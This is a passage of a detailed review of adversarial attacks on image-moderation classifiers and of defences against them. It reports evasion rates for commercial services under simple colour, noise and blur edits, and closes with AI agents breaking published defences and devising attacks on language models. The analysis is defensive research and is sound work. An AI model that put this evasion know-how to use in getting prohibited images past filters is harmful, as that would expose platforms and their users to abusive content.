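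Even before any attack, the classifiers passed many unsafe images and flagged many safe ones, so an offender facing filters like these may not need an attack. On the hate category, a widely used classifier called Q16 passed 30.6% of unsafe images and flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, passed only 14.4% of unsafe images but flagged 42.5% of safe ones. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 uploads were hateful, Q16 would miss about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 1,640 others. GPT-4V would miss about 14 and wrongly flag about 4,200. Ordinary uploads would cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers found their pictures by searching for terms related to unsafe content, and many of the safe ones probably looked suspicious.

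Qu and colleagues then attacked seven of the classifiers with full access to their weights, changing pixel values by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. They used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows the share of photographs from the web that each classifier still labelled correctly after the attack. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that gives an image a different label.

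| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

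The first five are conventional classifiers, and PGD left them with almost no correct answers. The last two are vision-language models, which resisted the attacks better. Qu and colleagues summarise each row by its average, but that average includes the harmless random noise. Q16's average is 41.7%, but an attacker who could read its weights would choose PGD and reduce its accuracy to 0.2%.

The vision-language models may also be easier to fool than they appeared under PGD. PGD did less damage to them than DeepFool did, but more damage than DeepFool to the other five models, so the researchers' version of PGD was probably not the strongest possible attack on them. These models answer in sentences, and the attack had to push the whole answer towards "safe" or "unsafe" instead of lowering a single score. Under the most effective attack on each model, LLaVA kept 45.8% of its correct answers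 and InstructBLIP kept 16.3%.

Most of the classifiers were easier to fool on AI-generated pictures. Their confidence scores for those pictures tended to be lower, so a smaller alteration could change the result. For a platform that receives many such pictures, a test on ordinary photographs would overstate how robust its filter is.

Qu and colleagues calculated a separate perturbation for each image rather than training a network to generate them. They couldn't attack GPT-4V this way because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients. Anyone trying to get an image past a commercial filter also lacks access to its gradients.

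### Three commercial services in 2026

In the largest of these tests, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) sent about 600,000 queries to the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. It used only simple edits that need no gradients, like those that sometimes beat calculated attacks in Alecci's 2023 experiments. Three of the edits change an image's colours in a fixed way, and four add an adjustable amount of noise or blur.

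The researchers compared the services using 1,000 images from a collection of pornography. They first submitted each image unedited and kept those the service flagged. An edit succeeded if the service judged the edited image safe. The table gives the results for the three fixed edits.

| Service | Images flagged before editing | Decisions reversed by the least effective edit | Decisions reversed by the most effective edit |
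|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 1.8% | 44.0% |
| Google | 985 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 1.3% | 8.1% |

The extremes correspond to about 8 of 985 images and 423 of 962. For adjustable edits, the researchers had to decide how much damage was acceptable. They used a similarity score on which 1 means identical. When they required a score of at least 0.6, one of these edits reversed 30% to 46% of decisions, depending on the service.

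The researchers tested OpenAI's service more widely because it is free, which also makes it attractive to small websites with no moderation team. The fixed edits reversed 16% to 35% of its decisions on sexual, violent and self-harm images from UnsafeBench, and 14% to 21% on a set of memes. Averaged over all the edits, decisions about self-harm were the easiest to reverse.

Even an 8% success rate would help a spammer who could submit unlimited pictures, since about one in 12 would get through, but it would be little use to someone who needed a particular picture to pass. The share of prohibited images that reach the public may differ from these rates, because a platform may have other checks before and after the service's decision.

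Alecci and colleagues say that the edited images remain recognisable, but they didn't test this on people. Their claim is easy to believe for photographs with altered colours, but less certain for heavy noise or blur. A similarity score is a poor substitute for human viewers, as Fazlija and colleagues found with other automated measures. When Alecci and colleagues removed the similarity limit and tried every strength, each adjustable edit eventually reversed OpenAI's decision on 86% to 100% of the flagged pornographic images. Some of those images may have been so degraded that "safe" was the correct label.

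The comparison between services depends partly on the cut-offs that Alecci and colleagues chose. Amazon and Google don't return a simple yes or no, so the researchers counted any warning label from Amazon as "unsafe" but only the two highest likelihood levels from Google. A platform with different cut-offs would get different results. The researchers also report no control in which they submitted the same unedited image twice, so some reversals may be borderline decisions that would have changed anyway.

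The meme reversals provide little evidence of whether OpenAI's service can combine a picture with its caption to recognise a hateful message. OpenAI's documentation limits the service's hate and harassment categories to text, and the service flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes before editing. It probably flagged many of those for something other than hate.

All of these figures count unsafe images that a service labeled safe after they were edited. The researchers didn't measure how often an edit made a service block a harmless image, so a service could have scored well in this audit by flagging nearly everything. They conclude that platforms shouldn't rely on any of these services alone. The results support that conclusion and also set a standard for learned attacks, which would have to beat edits that take almost no effort.

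### What offenders have been found using

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for evasive images that criminals had actually posted. They downloaded about four million images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and built a tool to find pornographic advertisements that at least one of four well-known detectors missed. It found 4,353, and 35.6% got past all four. This percentage doesn't show how often the detectors miss pornography in general, because the researchers kept only images that at least one detector had missed.

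The alterations were crude and plainly visible. Nearly half of the images contained added noise, and others had blurred or covered areas. The advertisers only needed viewers to understand what was on offer and read the contact details. Yuan and colleagues also searched for images with almost invisible changes that all four detectors missed, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such images, they made 200 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's method, and the tool detected 196. This is fairly good evidence that such images were absent from those two platforms in 2018, but it doesn't cover private messages, other countries or later years.

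Besides the filter, the advertisers faced account bans. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these images, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The largest campaign used 1,325 images, 1,238 of which were variants of one picture. By Awad and colleagues' estimates, a campaign of that size could justify training an attacking network instead of using a slower gradient attack, at least against some detectors. But the advertisers' alternative was easy edits that already worked.

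Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then obtained data from a company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not classify about 9,000 samples with confidence and passed them to experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. A smaller group that the researchers examined closely used tricks known for decades.

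This second piece of evidence has a gap, because a good adversarial example would make the detector confident that a phishing page was genuine, and so wouldn't appear among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that attackers don't use gradients. Yuan and colleagues' search is stronger in this respect because it used a separate tool to look for images that the ordinary detectors had passed.

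Cost is the main reason to expect offenders to prefer simple methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on calculated attacks. Fewer queries didn't mean less work, since the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a security company's head of AI, who says that the optimisation is cheap and the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. That argument gets weaker if software becomes cheaper to build.

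Other sources mostly agree, though they don't all add independent evidence. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, finds attacks on machine learning less common than ordinary security incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it is about attacks on computer networks and cites Apruzzese for the claim.

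Learned perturbations therefore seem unlikely to be a major cause of filter failures today. The same evidence suggests that offenders haven't needed them, which gives platforms no reason to feel secure. If a platform became good at resisting noise, blur and colour changes, offenders would have more reason to use a learned attack. An advertising network already has a stronger incentive, because it can inspect the ad blocker, needs the change to stay invisible and can reuse it on millions of pages.

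### How far EU and UK rules rely on filters

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates the automated filters that platforms choose to use, but Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users post. Article 15 requires platforms, with exemptions for small firms, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post must tell the user whether it used automated means, and under Article 20 it can't leave the decision on a user's complaint to software alone. The complaint rule helps people whose harmless images a filter has blocked, but it doesn't address harmful images that the filter has passed. An error rate measured on ordinary uploads can also be low even if the filter fails on altered images.

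The UK relies more directly on automated matching to find known images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom, the regulator under the Online Safety Act 2023, published its first codes of practice on illegal content in December 2024. They recommend that certain services, including large ones with a relevant risk, use perceptual hash matching to find these images. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed adding technology to detect material that isn't yet on any list. This would make filtering depend more heavily on classifiers, which are generally needed to find new images and are the stage that learned perturbations are best at fooling.

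## Defences and how well they hold

Classifiers need to be harder to fool if filters are to rely on them more. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most published defences into three groups: training the classifier on adversarial examples, cleaning each image before classifying it, and using a second network to detect and reject altered images. A platform can also limit how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

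### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has changed each image in the worst way the perturbation budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, δ for the perturbation, y for the correct label and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD usually approximates it:

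1. The trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the classifier's current weights.
2. The altered images replace the originals but keep the correct labels.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The weights have then changed, so the next batch needs a new attack.

The classifier then relies less on non-robust features, which help on ordinary photographs, so its accuracy on unaltered images usually falls. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiment it fell by more than half, an unusually large drop. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss and calls it a common trade-off.

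Adversarial training is also slow. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 takes ten PGD steps per batch, which multiplies the computation for each training step by nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gave lower accuracy, slower training and extra implementation work as the reasons why most image classifiers in real use did not use it. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so an unrestricted attack that recolours the picture may still succeed.

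### Using an attacking network as the trainer's opponent

An attacking network can replace PGD. It alters each batch in a single pass, and training then updates the attacking network to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. Xiao and colleagues suggested AdvGAN for this role because it is fast.

The attacking network may find an attack much weaker than the strongest possible one. If it makes similar changes to every photograph, the classifier can learn to resist those changes and remain vulnerable to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had this problem when they trained a classifier on a fixed set of universal patterns. An attacking network that keeps training can respond to the classifier's progress, but it may still settle on a narrow range of changes.

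### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against adversarial training. They applied three versions of this defence to each of three digit classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, producing 15 defended classifiers. AdvGAN's success rates ranged from 5.6% to 18.7% on digits and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 94.7% against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. It did better than FGSM and an optimisation-based attack on 14 of the 15 defended classifiers.

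Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN using only the weights of the undefended classifiers, then tested the resulting images on the defended versions, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. The paper presents these as white-box results, but they measure how well the attack transfers, and an attacker with the defended weights would probably do better.

The 29.5% came from a classifier hardened with a repeated attack, even though this is normally the best of the three kinds of training. FGSM and the optimisation attack also had their highest success rates on that classifier, at 22.8% and 21.4%. This is likely because the training had lowered its clean accuracy, so it already misclassified some of the images before any attack. Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended classifiers' clean accuracy, so this is hard to check.

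AdvGAN came first in a public contest to attack a hardened digit classifier built by Mądry's group, although it caused errors on at most 7.24% of the digits. It won because the other black-box attacks caused fewer. The paper's abstract says that AdvGAN came first "with 92.76% accuracy", which is the accuracy the classifier kept but is easy to misread as the attack's success rate. When Xiao and colleagues used the classifier's weights, its accuracy fell to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% under the optimisation attack and about 93.7% under PGD.

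### Robust accuracy on a public benchmark

Researchers often overestimate their own defences because they test them with weak attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking to make the tests comparable. The ranking uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which need the classifier's gradients and some only its outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under every one of the four attacks.

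The CIFAR figures below are from RobustBench, using its CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures are from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which tested 1,000 photographs.

| Images and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
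| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Adversarial training clearly helps, since 73.71% accuracy under attack is far better than zero. But an attacker with the weights can still fool the best CIFAR-10 classifier on about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right. For Swin-L, the figure is about 22% with half the perturbation budget. The best classifier for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, loses 43% of its correct answers.

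The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024. That could mean that progress has slowed, or only that researchers have stopped submitting.

Two entries in the ranking involve learned attacks. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019) scored 34.95%, but it used a small network, so its score isn't comparable with the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues got with a much larger one. *LAS-AT* (2022), which learns what attack settings to use during training, scored 56.26% with the WideResNet-34-10 architecture. Another training method scored 56.17% with the same architecture. The ranking therefore offers little evidence that training against a learned attack produces a more robust classifier than training against a well-chosen conventional attack.

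### Could a bigger classifier solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier partly on 300 million synthetic images. To find out whether more of the same would help, they trained many smaller ones and fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The study's best classifier used just over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and could be badly off. A better training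 method would also change the formula.

The researchers then asked whether people could do better than 90%. Three of them labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best classifier, and got about 64% right on average. If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, which is close to the predicted limit.

This agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a tiny sample. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack didn't cause all of the 9.5 percentage point shortfall. The attack was designed to fool the classifier, so the figure doesn't show how well people would classify images designed to fool humans.

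Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because, judging by the answers of the three people and GPT-4, they no longer seemed to show what their labels said. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. An altered image of a horse might look like some other animal, so "horse" would no longer clearly be the right answer. To get a perfect score on the standard test, a classifier would therefore have to disagree with people about some images. Without the invalid images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

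### When the attacker has to guess

The benchmark assumes the attacker has the classifier's weights, but few outsiders do. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, tested adversarial training against attackers who may have guessed wrong about the target's training data, architecture or class balance. They reused the three tasks from Alecci's earlier study, including telling cats from dogs, and compared ordinary training with nine forms of adversarial training. They ran about 130,000 tests using 13 attacks.

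They measured how much of an attack's success each defence removed:

(success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

Measured by the relative reduction in an attack's success rate, a defence that cuts the rate from 50% to 10% scores 80%. One that lets it rise from 2% to 3% scores −50%, although a rise of one percentage point hardly matters.

The most effective form of adversarial training overall was "adaptive" training, which makes new adversarial examples as the classifier learns and gradually increases the budget. It removed up to 96.69% of an attack's success on the easiest task. It is also the closest to the min-max problem, since most other forms used examples prepared in advance.

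In 20.53% of the tests, adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable than ordinary training did. However, 73% of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time in the first place. Attacks that had succeeded more than 60% of the time accounted for under 3% of the failures, and the extra damage in those cases was small.

Cases where the attacker was wrong about all three things made up 28.70% of all failures. The paper wrongly calls this share the "rate" of failure in those cases. Such cases made up about a quarter of the tests with calculated attacks, so adversarial training backfired only slightly more often there than elsewhere.

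Performance on clean images hardly changed, except with one of the nine forms. This is probably because only a fifth of the training images were adversarial, and telling cats from dogs is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. As in the AdvGAN experiment, the attackers always prepared their images on undefended classifiers. The results are therefore encouraging for a platform facing outsiders who don't know about its defence, but they give little evidence of how well the defence would hold against attackers who know about it.

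Adversarially trained classifiers can also be useful to attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) made adversarial examples on various surrogate models with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. Examples made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy more than examples from ordinary surrogates. If an adversarially trained network depends less on features that only it uses, an attack on it has to change features that other networks also use. Publishing the weights of such a network may therefore give attackers a better surrogate.

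### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning tries to remove the perturbation without changing the classifier. The simplest versions blur the image, compress it or reduce the number of colour levels. They need almost no computation and can undo a change that depends on exact pixel values. But Crawford and colleagues found that small random edits rarely undo an ordinary PGD attack.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning can do even better by applying the same blur at every step and computing the gradient through both the blur and the classifier. Xiao and colleagues noted in 2018 that such adapted attacks had already defeated most defences of this kind.

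*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more thorough method, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise alone can't fully explain the protection, though people often say it drowns out the perturbation. In the linear example from the start, a coordinated change of 2 steps out of 255 moved the classifier's score by 11.8, while random noise with a standard deviation of 64 steps would typically move it by only about 1. So the perturbation would still decide the label if the classifier received the noisy image. The protection has to come from the diffusion model, which rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about ordinary images and tends not to restore a faint artificial pattern.

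Adding too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, but adding too much may make the model replace details that matter, such as the writing on a hateful meme. The method also runs a large network many times for every upload, which is expensive for a platform that receives millions. An attacker can still follow the gradient through the denoising steps and average it over several runs to cancel the randomness. This takes a lot of memory and computation, so early evaluations used approximations that needed less. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used stronger attacks and found the protection considerably weaker than first reported.

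### Detecting altered images

A detector only has to recognise that an image has been altered, not what it originally showed, so that the platform can reject it or send it to a person. This seems easier than classifying the image correctly, and it often is when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at a budget of 8/255. It concluded that the benchmark is unrealistic because such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier, so it does nothing to avoid changes that a detector could easily find.

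In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and got past all of them, though some forced them to make larger changes to the image. Their basic approach was to treat the classifier and the detector as one larger classifier, with "adversarial" as an extra class. The attacker then looks for an image that this combined classifier assigns to the desired class, which means the detector has accepted it too. Several detectors that worked reasonably well on handwritten digits failed on CIFAR-10.

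Tramèr, who had worked on the attacks against ad blockers, later gave a more general reason for doubt. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), he showed that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier. Suppose that a system accepts clean images and labels them correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels any version changed by up to 8/255. One could then build a classifier that resists changes of up to 4/255:

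1. Take an image that an attacker has changed by at most 4/255.
2. Search all the images within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts. There must be at least one, because the clean original is within that distance.
3. Use the label the system gives to the accepted image.

The accepted image is within 4/255 of the attacker's image, which is within 4/255 of the original. The accepted image is therefore at most 8/255 from the original, and the system's label for it must be correct.

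The word "nearly" is needed because the search could take an impossibly long time. The argument doesn't rule out a practical detector that works where no practical classifier does. But it is a useful check on published results, because a detector that seems to work far better than the best robust classifiers do at half the distance would imply a huge advance in classification. More likely, the researchers tested it with too weak an attack.

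False alarms are another problem with detectors, as they are with human reviewers. If 1 upload in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce flags of which only about 9% are correct.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can stop an attack without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can search for them by ignoring it when calculating the gradient and including it when checking whether the attack worked. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues describe it as one of the most common reasons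 for false claims of robustness. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Some defences in the RobustBench ranking also proved weaker under further attacks. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that took account of the suppression lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original figure. The robust accuracy of another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences because no fixed set of attacks, including AutoAttack, can account for every new defence.

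A secret defence may hold up well against real attackers, who often don't know how it works and need more time to find out. But former employees may reveal it, attackers can experiment, and a platform can't measure how long the secret will last. These risks don't matter if the defence also works against attackers who know how it works.

### A guarantee, but a small one

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, so confidence in them doesn't depend on someone having tried the right attack. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small perturbation can only slightly change the distribution of these noisy copies, so it can't change the share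 given each label by much.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label has probability p₁ and no other label has a probability above p₂, then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 2.326 and −2.326:

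R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

This guarantee holds against every attack of that size, including those from an attacking network that nobody has built yet, but the size is small. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2, more than ten times the guaranteed radius of 1.16. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.16 would alter each value by only about three-quarters of one step out of 255. The radius doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which has an L2 distance of 1.7.

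More noise would increase the radius, but the classifier has to recognise the image through it. A radius of 12.2 with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, which is about five times the whole range from black to white and would obscure almost all of the photograph.

The probabilities must also be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude only that p₁ is at least about 0.993, allowing a 1-in-1,000 chance of error. The guaranteed radius is then 1.23. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, it would be about 1.9, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by just over half.

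Other methods can prove robustness to L-infinity changes directly, by calculating bounds on what the network could output for any allowed perturbation. One such classifier in the RobustBench ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is almost the same, 32.64%, so the proof underestimates its robustness only slightly, if at all. But the classifier labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly, which is too few for most purposes.

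None of these guarantees cover large, visible changes. Even a perfect guarantee at 8/255 wouldn't stop an uploader from fooling the classifier by covering part of a picture or changing its colours.

### Query limits, layers and reviewers

A platform can also make attacks harder without changing the classifier. Dynamic distillation, for example, relies on sending newly altered images to the target in every round. To hinder such attacks, the platform can limit uploads per account, give only a decision instead of a score, and delay its answer. It can also look for long runs of nearly identical uploads, which ordinary users seldom produce but an attacker does when repeatedly adjusting one picture.

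Limits also help against people who try several edits. In the commercial filter audit, the best fixed edit got past OpenAI's service roughly 8% of the time. If each edited copy of a picture had an independent 8% chance of passing, at least one of 12 copies would pass about 63% of the time. Banning the account after three attempts would reduce that to 22%. The attempts aren't independent, since a picture that fails once may be hard to disguise with any edit, so extra attempts probably help less than these figures suggest.

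An attacker can get around upload limits by using many accounts. Transfer attacks avoid the limits almost entirely, because the attacker does all the preparation on a surrogate model and may upload only the finished image. Strict limits would also annoy legitimate users who upload a lot.

Adding layers seems more promising, but the benefit depends on whether the layers miss the same images. If two classifiers each miss 10% of adversarial images, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If 60% of the images that fool one also fool the other, 6% get past both. The second case is more realistic for two similar networks, because adversarial images tend to transfer between them. Layers of different kinds, such as hash matching, text recognition and account history, share fewer weaknesses that a single perturbation could exploit. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an arrangement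 of this sort in Facebook's spam filter.

Human reviewers are the defence least likely to share a classifier's mistakes, but a filter that sends them only images with borderline scores will miss those that fool the classifier completely. Random checks don't find many either. If a platform publishes a million images a day, 100 of them prohibited, and reviewers check 1,000 at random, they will find one about every ten days. It makes more sense to check images on which two different classifiers disagree, and any image that is spreading quickly. Checking fast-spreading images works even if an attack has fooled every classifier, though only after some people have seen them.

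### AI agents as testers

Testing a defence properly used to require an expert to study it and design an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this work AI agents can do. They collected 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers and added 24 exercises, simplified versions of published defences, from a self-study course Carlini had co-written. An agent got the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to reduce the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

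In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 75% of the exercises, and another broke 21% of the research defences. In the later conference version, the strongest group of agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences.

The gap between the exercises and the research code suggests that understanding the attack was not the main obstacle. The agents often couldn't get the old code working in a form they could attack, and in the first version none of them broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Their failures therefore aren't evidence that those defences are robust. Since these are largely programming problems, the 2025 figures almost certainly understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents designing new attacks on language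 models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

The attacks in *Claudini* need access to the target's weights, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* worked from the defence's source code. A platform can give an agent both for its own filter, but an outsider usually can't. Testing one defence in the first version of the study cost less than $4 in model fees, so a platform could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes its classifier.
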